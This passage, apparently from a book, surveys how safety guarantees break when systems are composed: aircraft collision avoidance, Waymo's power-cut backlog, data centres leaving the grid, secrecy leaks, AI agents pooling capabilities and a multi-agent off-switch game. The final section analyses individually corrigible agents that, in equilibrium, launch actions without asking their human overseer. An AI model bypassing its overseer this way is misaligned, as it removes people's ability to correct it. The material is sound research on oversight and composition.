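A check of a single network is *open-loop*. A *closed-loop* check also includes the aircraft's motion, because each turn changes the geometry of the encounter and therefore the next input. Let s be the state of the encounter, N the network in use and f the rule of motion. The advisory is a = N(s), and the state one second later is s′ = f(s, a). An open-loop property restricts a for certain values of s. Closed-loop safety requires that no sequence of states starting with the aircraft far apart ends in a collision.

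Researchers had made closed-loop checks before 2022, but only for fixed speeds or small sets of starting positions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover the full operating range. They made the system's task easier by assuming perfect sensors, an ownship that followed each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

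Their method works backwards from collisions.

1. Round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the networks. The networks then receive a limited number of distinct inputs, and the computer can simply run them on each one.
2. Divide all possible collisions into small sets. The first attempt used 1,267,200 of them.
3. For each set, calculate where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
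4. Run the networks on those earlier states, and keep only the states in which they would have issued the advisory that led to the collision.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4. If no earlier states remain, that set is unreachable. If the search gets back to aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, about 10 nautical miles, it has found an unsafe encounter for the rounded system.
6. Replay that encounter without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collide, make the grid finer and start again.

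Bak and Tran proved that this process ends with either a safety proof for the rounded system or a collision in the original one. For the full operating range, the process usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

In one example, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The ownship flies at 114 feet per second, and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second. If both kept their starting speeds and headings, they would pass more than 4,000 feet apart. For the first seven seconds, the advisory is "clear of conflict". Then, with the aircraft about 54,500 feet apart, the system advises a weak right turn. It keeps advising right turns, some of them strong, and 54 seconds later these have caused a near-collision, with the ownship about 250 feet from the intruder.

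The 2017 proofs remain true in this encounter. The properties about an intruder directly ahead do not apply to one coming from behind, and the property about a slow, distant intruder does not apply to one that is almost ten times faster than the ownship. More generally, a proof that a network advises a turn does not establish that the turn comes soon enough, or that the advisories over the next minute produce a safe path. In another of the unsafe encounters, the system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the ownship is too slow to get away.

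These examples show a fault in a single system, with no second automated aircraft involved, but they have the same logical form as the uncovered outcome in the warehouse corridor. Each network can satisfy the properties proved for it while the sequence of their advisories still ends in a collision, because those properties together do not guarantee safe separation.

Random testing would have found few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in the system's original evaluation. A batch averaged about 17 unsafe encounters when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when their relative altitude was changing, so most of those batches contained none. The usual measure compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system, so a system can score well while causing some collisions itself.

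The method also proved that the rounded system is safe in the model if the ownship always flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes. At a slightly lower speed, 964 feet per second, the search found a collision in the original system. The networks were an early prototype, so these results don't establish whether a finished product would be safe. The proof also doesn't cover encounters between two aircraft with the same software, because the model assumes that the intruder never turns. If both aircraft used ACAS Xu, each would react to the other's turns, and the assumption would be false for both.

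### A proof for any number of aircraft

Checking each pair of aircraft separately doesn't guarantee safety when there are many, because a turn away from one aircraft may be a turn towards another. Loos, Renshaw and Platzer (2013), in *Formal Verification of Distributed Aircraft Controllers*, started from the problem that sensors cover only the nearby airspace, so a manoeuvre can look safe locally when it is not. They proved that a class of collision-avoidance controllers (the software that steers each aircraft) never lets aircraft get too close, however many there are, and even if new ones approach during a manoeuvre.

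The proof built on earlier work by Platzer's research group. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a page about that work, describes a "roundabout" manoeuvre with curved paths that real aircraft can fly. The group verified the manoeuvre by combining proofs of its parts. Aircraft that arrive late were harder to handle, because a normal model of moving aircraft has a fixed list of positions and speeds, and the list grows when another aircraft appears. In *Quantified Differential Invariants*, Platzer called this case "essentially unsolved" and introduced a proof technique for systems whose number of participants changes while they run.

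A simplified scheme, different from the one in the 2013 paper, shows how a proof can cover any number of aircraft. The aim is to keep all aircraft at least 150 metres apart. Suppose every aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and can circle to the left at 3 degrees per second, which gives a circle with a radius of about 3.8 km. An aircraft's "centre" at any moment is the point it would circle around if it began to turn then. The centre stays still while the aircraft circles and moves at 200 metres per second while the aircraft flies straight.

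The invariant is that any two centres are at least 7.8 km apart. Each aircraft is always 3.8 km from its own centre, so the invariant keeps any two aircraft at least 150 metres apart (distances are rounded). Once a second, all aircraft apply the same rule at the same time. Each flies straight for the next second if every other centre is at least 8.2 km from its own, and otherwise circles.

- If two aircraft both circle, their centres do not move.
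- If one flies straight, the gap between the centres shrinks by at most 200 metres.
- If both fly straight, it shrinks by at most 400 metres, from at least 8.2 km to at least 7.8 km.

The invariant therefore holds after every step. The argument covers any pair of aircraft, so it applies to any number of them. A new aircraft can join at any time, as long as its centre is at least 7.8 km from all the others. Local sensors are enough, because each aircraft needs only the positions and headings of others within about 16 km.

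Unlike the warehouse robots' proof, this one covers the case where a copy of the same system approaches at full speed. However, the invariant guarantees only that the aircraft stay separated, not that they reach their destinations. Two aircraft that meet head-on will both start circling and never leave, because they are still too close to each other after every loop, much as Alice's and Bob's copies of Call ASAP keep trying forever.

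Such a guarantee holds only if every aircraft participates. The theorem of Loos and colleagues covers only aircraft that run the controllers they analysed, including aircraft that arrive late. In the simplified scheme, an aircraft that flies straight when the rule requires it to circle can hit another that is following the rule. Installing the same equipment on every aircraft does not ensure participation. The two aircraft at Überlingen carried the same model of TCAS, which issued compatible commands to both, but one crew followed instructions from the ground instead.

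## Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, as Fortune (2025) reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Alphabet's Waymo runs a driverless taxi service there, and that evening many of its cars stopped in traffic lanes or in the middle of junctions. The cars all had the same operator, and by the company's account the delays arose while they were following their instructions, whereas at Überlingen one crew had departed from the TCAS command.

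### The rule for a dark traffic light

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns to cross. A car that is unsure may ask remote staff to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published days after the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution and they had worked in smaller outages. On the day of the fire, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

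For one car this is a sensible rule. A short wait costs little, and entering a junction at the wrong moment could kill someone.

Waymo engineered and tested the rule but did not formally prove it, and California does not require a proof. Before commercial use, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) now requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for light vehicles and a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A proof of the rule would probably not have helped, because every car could have followed it all evening, never entering a dark junction unless the car was confident or a person had confirmed.

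### What the fleet did

The most detailed account is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Waymo reports that some signals were dark by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending remote staff far more requests for confirmation than usual, and staff took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back to depots.

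Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the CPUC's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with that percentage. SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and gives no separate figure for cars waiting on remote staff.

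SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and in seven incidents stationary cars held up public transport. The agency warns that its records are incomplete and that it cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. The queue for remote staff does not explain every incident, because firefighters arriving at the substation had to move a Waymo car at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests.

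The shared resource was the remote staff's time. Each car's rule drew on it, but the rule as Waymo describes it did not depend on how many other cars were doing the same. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge also slowed answers on the hotline that emergency services use to get a car moved. Dispatchers called that line 31 times for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Six months earlier, dispatchers had made five calls to the line during another emergency and, according to SFMTA, got no effective response.

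Road space was also limited. According to a commentary from CIS, a research centre at Stanford University, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if they handle each car separately.

This was either a broken assumption or an uncovered outcome, depending on the specification one imagines for the car. If the car only has to stay out of a junction until it is sure it can enter safely, every waiting car met its specification, and the blocked streets were an uncovered outcome. If it must also clear the road within a minute, its safety case has to assume that staff answer quickly, and the other cars' requests broke that assumption by delaying the answers.

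### A queue with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten remote staff each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. During a power cut, each car sends a confirmation request after an average of ten minutes of driving and stands still until it gets an answer.

A single car stops for 30 seconds at a time. With 100 cars, nearly ten requests arrive each minute, and the staff keep up easily. With 300 cars, 30 requests arrive each minute at first, so the backlog grows by about ten cars in the first minute. About 40 cars are stopped after five minutes, and about 95 after half an hour.

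The backlog levels off at 100 because a standing car makes no new requests. Staff release 20 cars a minute, and each drives for ten minutes before it sends another request, so at most 200 cars can be moving. In a fleet of N cars, where N is more than 210, N − 200 cars are standing and each waits (N − 200)/20 minutes for an answer. The table assumes that requests arrive evenly.

| Cars in the area | Driving | Standing | Wait for each answer |
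|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 30 seconds |
| 300 | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 500 | 200 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 800 | 200 | 600 | 30 minutes |

Beyond 210 cars, each car added to the fleet leaves one more car stopped in the road. The rule is the same in every row, and a test with 100 cars would show no problem. The same thing can happen when AI agents overload a shared job queue.

Several remedies would work in the example. Five more staff would keep all 300 cars moving. Halving the requests per car would too, because the original ten staff could then support 400 moving cars. Staff could also tell every car at once that the lights in a district are out, which would make most of the requests unnecessary. Or the operator could enforce a shared limit of about 200 cars in the area.

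Suspending the service takes longer to help, because cars must still pass dark junctions on their way to a depot. San Francisco received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension, though some may have concerned cars that had stopped earlier.

### Changes by Waymo and the regulators

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the kind of requests that caused the backlog. At the March hearing, the company apologised and described further training for hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders cannot work out how large an outage the fleet could now handle.

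Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. Others disagreed. The engineers Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings argue in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. SFMTA asked the state to require operators to have emergency plans in proportion to their fleet size and to test them in exercises with city agencies.

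The regulations the DMV adopted in April 2026 cover part of this. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV may limit fleet size when public safety requires it. The DMV's summary mentions qualifications and training for remote staff but no minimum number per car. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

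Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state to set standards for major events and emergencies, including proof that the systems can handle large-scale incidents. Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews had not worked as designed.

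In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Waymo expand into more of California. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and pointed to the December outage. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that this objection did not count because staff could only decide whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. Staff did ask how the company protects riders during major disruptions, and they accepted its answer. The DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road, and the CPUC is considering wider policy in its rulemaking.

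Waymo cars got stuck again in November 2026, this time on flooded streets. Several caused traffic jams during a storm before the company paused the service (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On 22 November, Lurie announced that Waymo had agreed to pause again from the next day, ahead of another storm (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). An early pause prevents the cars from getting stuck whatever their individual rules are, but it leaves the city without the service. Because flooding is a different problem from dark signals, these events don't show whether the January changes would prevent another backlog.

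### Data centres that left the grid together

Waymo's cars were connected to one company, which could see the requests rising and send all of them an instruction. In July 2024, data centres in Virginia disconnected from the electricity grid at the same moment without any such link. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, reconstructs the event but places it only in the eastern grid. Stradford (2025), writing for the consultancy TRC, identifies the state.

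At about 7 p.m. on 10 July, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a lasting fault. Equipment on the line cut the power, then automatically tried to restore it several times in case the fault had cleared, but the fault was still there each time. The voltage supplied to nearby customers therefore dipped six times within 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

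Data centres switch to batteries or generators when the voltage dips, to protect their computers. Many were also set to stay on backup power after repeated dips, typically three within a minute, until someone reconnected them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres whose own equipment had disconnected them.

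The grid then had more generation than it needed. Its frequency rose slightly, from 60 to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage reached 7% above nominal before operators brought it down. NERC did not consider either dangerous. It was more concerned that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations but not for a loss of demand on this scale.

The sites responded in the same way without needing to communicate, because the same dips reached all of them and they followed similar rules. The shared resource was the grid's capacity to absorb a sudden change. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that "no individual setting was wrong". Companies had copied designs from site to site, and nobody had coordinated the counting rule with the power line's repeated attempts to reconnect. No minute of the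 disturbance contained more than four dips, so the small change of requiring five would have kept the rule from taking effect.

NERC issued recommendations in September 2025 and a stronger alert in May 2026, with seven "essential actions" for grid companies. These are not mandatory and carry no penalties (Morgan Lewis, *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations*, 2026). On 22 July 2026 it happened again in northern Virginia, after a fault on a single line. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, puts the loss at 3.8 gigawatts, more than twice that of 2024 and the largest such event in the history of the regional grid operator, PJM. PJM reported that the main grid's reliability was not affected, and began to consider requiring data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. Six days before the event, federal regulators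 had ordered NERC to file reliability standards for such sites by 31 December 2026.

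## Proofs that safety and secrecy can be lost when systems are combined

Accidents revealed the failures in San Francisco and Virginia, but an accident alone cannot show whether a better check of each system would have prevented it. For some properties, a theorem can show this. Researchers have proved that secrecy, containment and willingness to accept correction can each hold for every system in a group and still fail for the group as a whole. Some of this work also identifies a stricter condition on each system that prevents the failure, though imposing it usually has drawbacks.

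### Keeping secrets from public users

In the 1980s, computer security researchers wanted one machine to serve people with different government clearances. But a cleared user might run a *Trojan horse*, a program that secretly passes information to an accomplice without clearance. Inspection may not reveal every such program, so the researchers looked for a property that would keep the whole system secure even with malicious programs on it.

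Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed *noninterference*, the requirement that what secret users do does not affect what public users see. A deterministic system, one whose inputs completely determine its outputs, meets this requirement if deleting the secret inputs from a sequence of inputs never changes the public outputs. Later research contains many variations of this definition, according to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025).

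Many real systems are not deterministic, because their outputs also depend on timing or chance. For these systems, Ian Sutherland proposed *deducibility security* in 1986. It requires that whatever a public user observes be consistent with every possible sequence of secret inputs, so the user can't work out what secret users did, or even whether they did anything.

### Two secure systems that leak when connected

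In papers from 1987 and 1988, Daryl McCullough showed that secure systems can leak information when connected. He also co-wrote a report for a US Air Force laboratory, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), which works through an example with two systems, A and B.

System A can receive and send secret signals at any time. At an unpredictable moment, it publicly sends "stop". It then publicly sends "odd" or "even", depending on the total number of secret signals it received and sent before "stop".

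A is secure on its own. A public user who sees "odd" learns nothing about the secret inputs, because A may or may not have sent an extra signal that changed the count from even to odd. System B works the same way, except that it receives "stop" instead of sending it, and it is secure on its own for the same reason.

The two systems are then connected so that each one's secret outputs become secret inputs of the other, and A's "stop" goes to B. Both can still receive secret signals from outside. A signal between them raises both counts by one, but a signal from outside raises only one count.

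| Secret signals from outside | Signals between A and B | A's count | B's count | Public outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | even, even |
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | odd, odd |
| One, to A | 4 | 5 | 4 | odd, even |
| One, to A | 5 | 6 | 5 | even, odd |

A public user who sees two different words knows that somebody outside sent a secret signal, so the combined system is not deducibility secure. The leak is small because two outside signals would make the words match again. But Brackin and colleagues warn that several slightly leaky systems can combine into a very leaky one. By contrast, some other privacy guarantees weaken by a known amount when systems combine.

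Each system still meets its own specification. Someone who saw only A's word or only B's would learn nothing. Neither specification covers the leak, because neither includes a user who compares the two words.

### Why secrecy differs from an invariant

A *trace* is the record of one run of a system. An invariant, like any safety property in the narrow sense, is a *trace property*, which means that an inspector can judge each run separately. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) says that a system with the set of traces T satisfies a trace property P if T ⊆ P, meaning that every run the system can produce is acceptable.

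Secrecy does not fit this definition. *Hypercontracts* (2021) proves this using systems with one secret input bit and one public output bit. A system that always outputs 0 is secure, and so is one that always outputs 1. Together they produce all four combinations of input and output, so a trace property that accepts both systems must accept all four. It then also accepts a system that copies the secret bit to the public output.

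*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) therefore introduced properties of sets of runs. A *hyperproperty* H is a collection of sets of traces, and a system satisfies H if its set of traces T is in H, so the inspector has to consider all the system's runs together. For a deterministic system, two runs with the same public inputs but different public outputs prove a leak.

Nondeterministic systems are harder to judge. *Concurrent Hyperproperties* (2023) describes a condition called generalized noninterference, which is closely related to deducibility security. It requires that for any two runs π and π′, there is a third run π″ with the public events of π and the secret events of π′. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) explains that no fixed number of runs can prove that a system violates this condition, because an inspector would have to establish that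 the third run does not exist.

The leak appears when A and B are connected because connecting two systems removes some of their joint runs, and deducibility security depends on certain runs existing. Observers cannot deduce what the secret users did as long as runs with different secret inputs would look the same to them. While A and B were apart, A could output "odd" and B "even" without any secret input from outside, but that run is impossible once they are connected. By contrast, removing runs never breaks an invariant, because a condition that holds in all runs also holds in any subset of them.

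### McCullough's stronger condition

B causes the problem. Suppose "stop" arrives when B has counted no signals, so B outputs "even". If a secret signal had arrived immediately before "stop", B would have output "odd" because it would have had no chance to send another signal to hide the difference. A avoids this problem because it sends "stop" itself and can always send one more secret signal first.

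McCullough's stronger condition, *restrictiveness*, rules out systems like B. It treats a system as a machine that moves between states. Two states are equivalent if they contain the same public information, and two sequences of signals are equivalent if their public parts match. A machine is restrictive if it meets these conditions:

- It can accept any input in any state.
- Equivalent inputs take equivalent states to equivalent states.
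- If a state can produce some output, every equivalent state can produce an equivalent output, and the machine's resulting states are again equivalent.

A secret input on its own is equivalent to no input, so it must leave the public part of the state unchanged. B violates this requirement because a secret signal changes what B will output after "stop".

Restrictiveness is compositional. The proof treats the two connected machines as one machine, whose state is a pair of states. If two pairs are equivalent and machine A produces an output in the first, then by the third condition it can produce an output with the same public part in the second. Any of these signals that go to machine B as inputs also have matching public parts, so by the second condition B's states remain equivalent. The combined machine therefore meets the third condition, and similar arguments establish the other two. Engineers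 can then add any number of restrictive machines, one at a time, and the whole system remains restrictive.

A program that receives information only from its own security level or below, and sends it only to its own level or above, is automatically restrictive, even if it is a Trojan horse. Engineers therefore need a proof only for the few trusted programs that handle several levels, such as a file server.

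However, restrictiveness excludes systems like B, which leaks nothing on its own. It is also awkward to apply to machines that share memory, and Brackin and colleagues developed a separate version for them. Another approach is to limit how systems are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are combined without feedback. They also found a way to connect systems that preserves noninterference when there is feedback. A and B have feedback because secret signals pass between them in both directions, as messages do between two AI agents in conversation.

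Cryptographers found a similar problem with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Oded Goldreich and Hugo Krawczyk proved that protocols that are each zero-knowledge can lose that property when run in parallel. In 2001, Ran Canetti published a definition of security, *universal composability*, that avoids this problem. A protocol meets the definition if no surrounding system can distinguish it from an ideal version in which a trusted party carries out the task. Because the definition covers every surrounding system, the protocol stays secure whatever else runs beside it. For some tasks, however, no protocol can meet this stricter standard unless the parties first share some trusted setup.

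### Agents that pool their capabilities

In March 2026, Cosimo Spera of the company Minerva CQ published *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which concerns what AI agents can do when they combine their abilities, rather than what an observer can learn, as in secrecy. In the paper's model, a *capability* is anything a system can do, such as searching for flights. A rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in the set S can also obtain every capability in the set T. The rules form a hypergraph, because one rule can link any number of capabilities.

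The *closure* of a set A, written cl(A), is everything that a system can eventually obtain if it starts with A:

1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Find every rule whose prerequisites are all in the set, and add its results.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Spera illustrates this with an agent that books a trip to Paris. It starts with two capabilities: understanding the customer's request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request allows it to search for flights, hotels and visa rules. The flight and hotel searches, together with the profile, allow it to find the best price, which leads to bookings. After five rounds the agent has all twelve capabilities in the example, including a discounted bundle that requires a flight, a hotel and insurance.

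Let F be a set of forbidden capabilities. A set A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from F. Spera's central theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof uses only three capabilities: u₁ is reading the payroll file, u₂ is sending e-mail to outsiders, and f is leaking the payroll. The only rule is ({u₁, u₂}, {f}), and f is forbidden.

- An agent with only u₁ is safe, because cl({u₁}) = {u₁}.
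- An agent with only u₂ is safe, because cl({u₂}) = {u₂}.
- Together they are unsafe, because cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Agents that are each safe alone can be unsafe together only if some rule has at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, any forbidden capability the group could reach would follow from a single starting capability, and an agent with that capability would already be unsafe alone.

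The same idea gives a test for groups of any size, which Spera calls coalitions. A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if you remove any one of them. A group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. Suppose a fraudulent payment requires registering a supplier, approving an invoice and releasing the money, and each of three agents can do a different one of these. The three agents together fail the test even though every pair passes, so checking pairs is not enough, as was also the case for telephone features.

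Spera proposes computing the list of minimal unsafe sets in advance and checking each new group against it. The list can be very long. If a forbidden capability has twenty prerequisites and each can be obtained in two ways, there are more than a million minimal unsafe sets. It is simpler to pool the agents' capabilities and compute the closure once. With n capabilities and m rules of at most k prerequisites each, the number of steps is roughly proportional to n + mk, which is fast even for large systems.

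### How much the theorem adds

Three of the paper's further mathematical claims are wrong as stated, although the central theorem does not depend on them.

- The paper classifies the problem of deciding whether a given set is minimal unsafe as coNP-complete, which would make it infeasible for large sets under standard assumptions. In fact it is easy. Compute the closure of the whole set, then the closure with each capability removed in turn. A set of ten capabilities takes eleven computations.
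- The paper classifies the problem of detecting whether joint rules produce any new capability as P-complete, which would make it hard to speed up with parallel computing. The proof establishes this only for one named capability. To find out whether there is any at all, it is enough to look for a joint rule that adds something new and whose prerequisites are all obtainable through single-prerequisite rules.
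- The paper claims that acquiring capabilities has diminishing returns, and derives a guarantee for a planning method from this. The payroll example contradicts it. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, but adding u₂ to a set that contains u₁ gains two, u₂ and f.

To find out how common joint rules are, Spera analysed 900 records of AI agents using tools, 500 from the public collection ToolBench and 400 from another, TaskBench. Of these, 383 (42.6%) contained at least one joint dependency, a step that required two or more capabilities at once. The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench. Software inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people who labelled a sample of 50 records by hand largely agreed with each other. Spera planned to repeat the analysis on two further collections but had no results yet.

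These figures show that AI agents often need several capabilities at once for ordinary work. They do not measure how often such a combination is dangerous, and Spera does not claim that they do. Many of the dependencies would be as harmless as the hotel bundle.

Spera also concedes that the basic observation is old. Logicians knew it in the 1970s from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have long studied attackers who combine privileges. Spera sees the contribution as a precise version of this observation for AI agents. Spera has a provisional patent on the methods, and so has a commercial reason to stress their importance.

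The biggest practical difficulty is that the model needs a complete list of rules as input. The closure cannot reveal a danger that depends on a missing rule, and nobody has a complete list of what AI agents can do with each pair or trio of tools. Zhang and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their monitor for harness changes. The model can also overestimate danger, because it treats agents in a group as sharing everything, even if they never communicate.

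Spera writes that better design of the components cannot repair the failure, which is true if each agent only has to be safe alone. A stricter requirement on each agent does repair it. For example, if no agent may read the payroll file, no group of agents can read it either. In general, a company could pick one capability from every minimal unsafe set and deny it to all its agents. Like restrictiveness, this rule also excludes harmless systems, such as an agent that can read the payroll file but cannot send e-mail.

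### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

An AI agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are each corrigible may not be corrigible as a group. They build on the off-switch game, a single-agent model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues published in 2017.

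In the original game, an agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The action has some value u for both the agent and the human, which may be negative, and switching off has the value 0. The human knows u but makes mistakes. The agent does not know u and has only a probability distribution over it. If the agent waits, the human approves the action with this probability:

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

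The number β measures how error-prone the human is. A human with β close to 0 almost always decides correctly, and one with a very large β does little better than a coin toss. With β = 1, the human approves an action worth −1 about 27% of the time.

The agent counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as acting or switching off. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent whose belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is corrigible exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). For example, if σ and β are both 1, |μ| can be at most 0.5. An unsure agent benefits from the human's knowledge, but a confident one expects the human's mistakes to outweigh that benefit.

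When there are several agents, they all choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off. An agent is individually corrigible if waiting is a best choice when all the others are off. The definition for the group uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no agent would do better by changing only its own. The group is corrigible if "everyone waits" is an equilibrium and, in every equilibrium without random choices, waiting is a best choice for every agent.

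In the paper's main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking the manager, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the joint value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent is optimistic about its own campaign (mean 0.48) and pessimistic about the other (mean −0.48). All standard deviations and β are 1. Each cell below gives the value agent 1 expects, then the value agent 2 expects.

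| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 asks | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 asks** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent is corrigible alone, because asking is worth 0.49 and launching 0.48 when the other campaign is off. But if both agents plan to ask, agent 1 would do slightly better by launching, at 0.41 instead of 0.39. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from asking, so it launches too. Neither then gains by changing its choice, and this is the only equilibrium without random choices. Both agents bypass the manager, although each expects a worse result than if both had asked.

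The agent launches instead of asking because asking would let an error-prone manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money. Launching removes that option.

### When corrigibility carries over

The proof reduces an agent's choice in a group to the choice of an agent acting alone. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's action changes the total value by z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂, where f gives the value of both actions together. Agrawal and colleagues prove that agent 1 prefers to wait exactly when a lone agent would, if its action were worth z. The limit σ²/(2β) therefore applies to z instead of u₁.

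In the advertising example, z = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects z to be 0.384 on average, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit is 0.16 and the expected value is far above it. Sharing the budget reduced the expected value of agent 1's decision a little and the uncertainty much more, and the agent had been willing to ask because of that uncertainty.

Corrigibility carries over when the values of the actions add up, so that f(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + u₂. Then z = u₁, and the condition is the same as for agent 1 alone. Each action by agent 2 adds the same amount to the value of all of agent 1's options, so it cannot change which is best. This holds for any number of agents and does not require normal distributions. If each agent strictly prefers waiting when it is alone, everyone waiting is the only equilibrium without random choices. Two campaigns with separate budgets and customers would come close to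 this case.

Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because it can fail when the value of the two actions together differs even slightly from the sum of their separate values. If the actions are worth 0.15 more together, an agent with a mean of 0.4 has an effective mean of 0.55, above the limit of 0.5, but an agent with a mean of 0.2 would still wait, since 0.35 is below the limit. Agents that strictly prefer to wait will therefore still do so under some interaction, and a developer could calculate how much. Stronger interactions cause failures over a wide range of means. With the advertising agents' shared budget, both agents launching is an equilibrium whenever the optimistic mean is above 0.3 and the pessimistic mean is its exact opposite.

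The result also depends on the human making mistakes. If the human always chose the best available option, waiting would never be worse than acting, whatever the agents believed about each other. Giving the human better information would therefore help, as would separating the agents' tasks so that their combined value is closer to the sum of their individual values.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both wait for human guidance, each gets 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does better by matching the other's choice, so both waiting and both acting are equilibria, and the group does not count as corrigible. Reliable communication might be enough to prevent both from acting. It would help the advertising agents less, because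 agent 1 prefers to launch even if it knows that agent 2 will ask.

The model has only one human overseer and leaves out communication, agents that move in turn, and agents that learn from each other. Very little other work exists on the question. The earlier paper *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) models two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, but analyses only two special cases.

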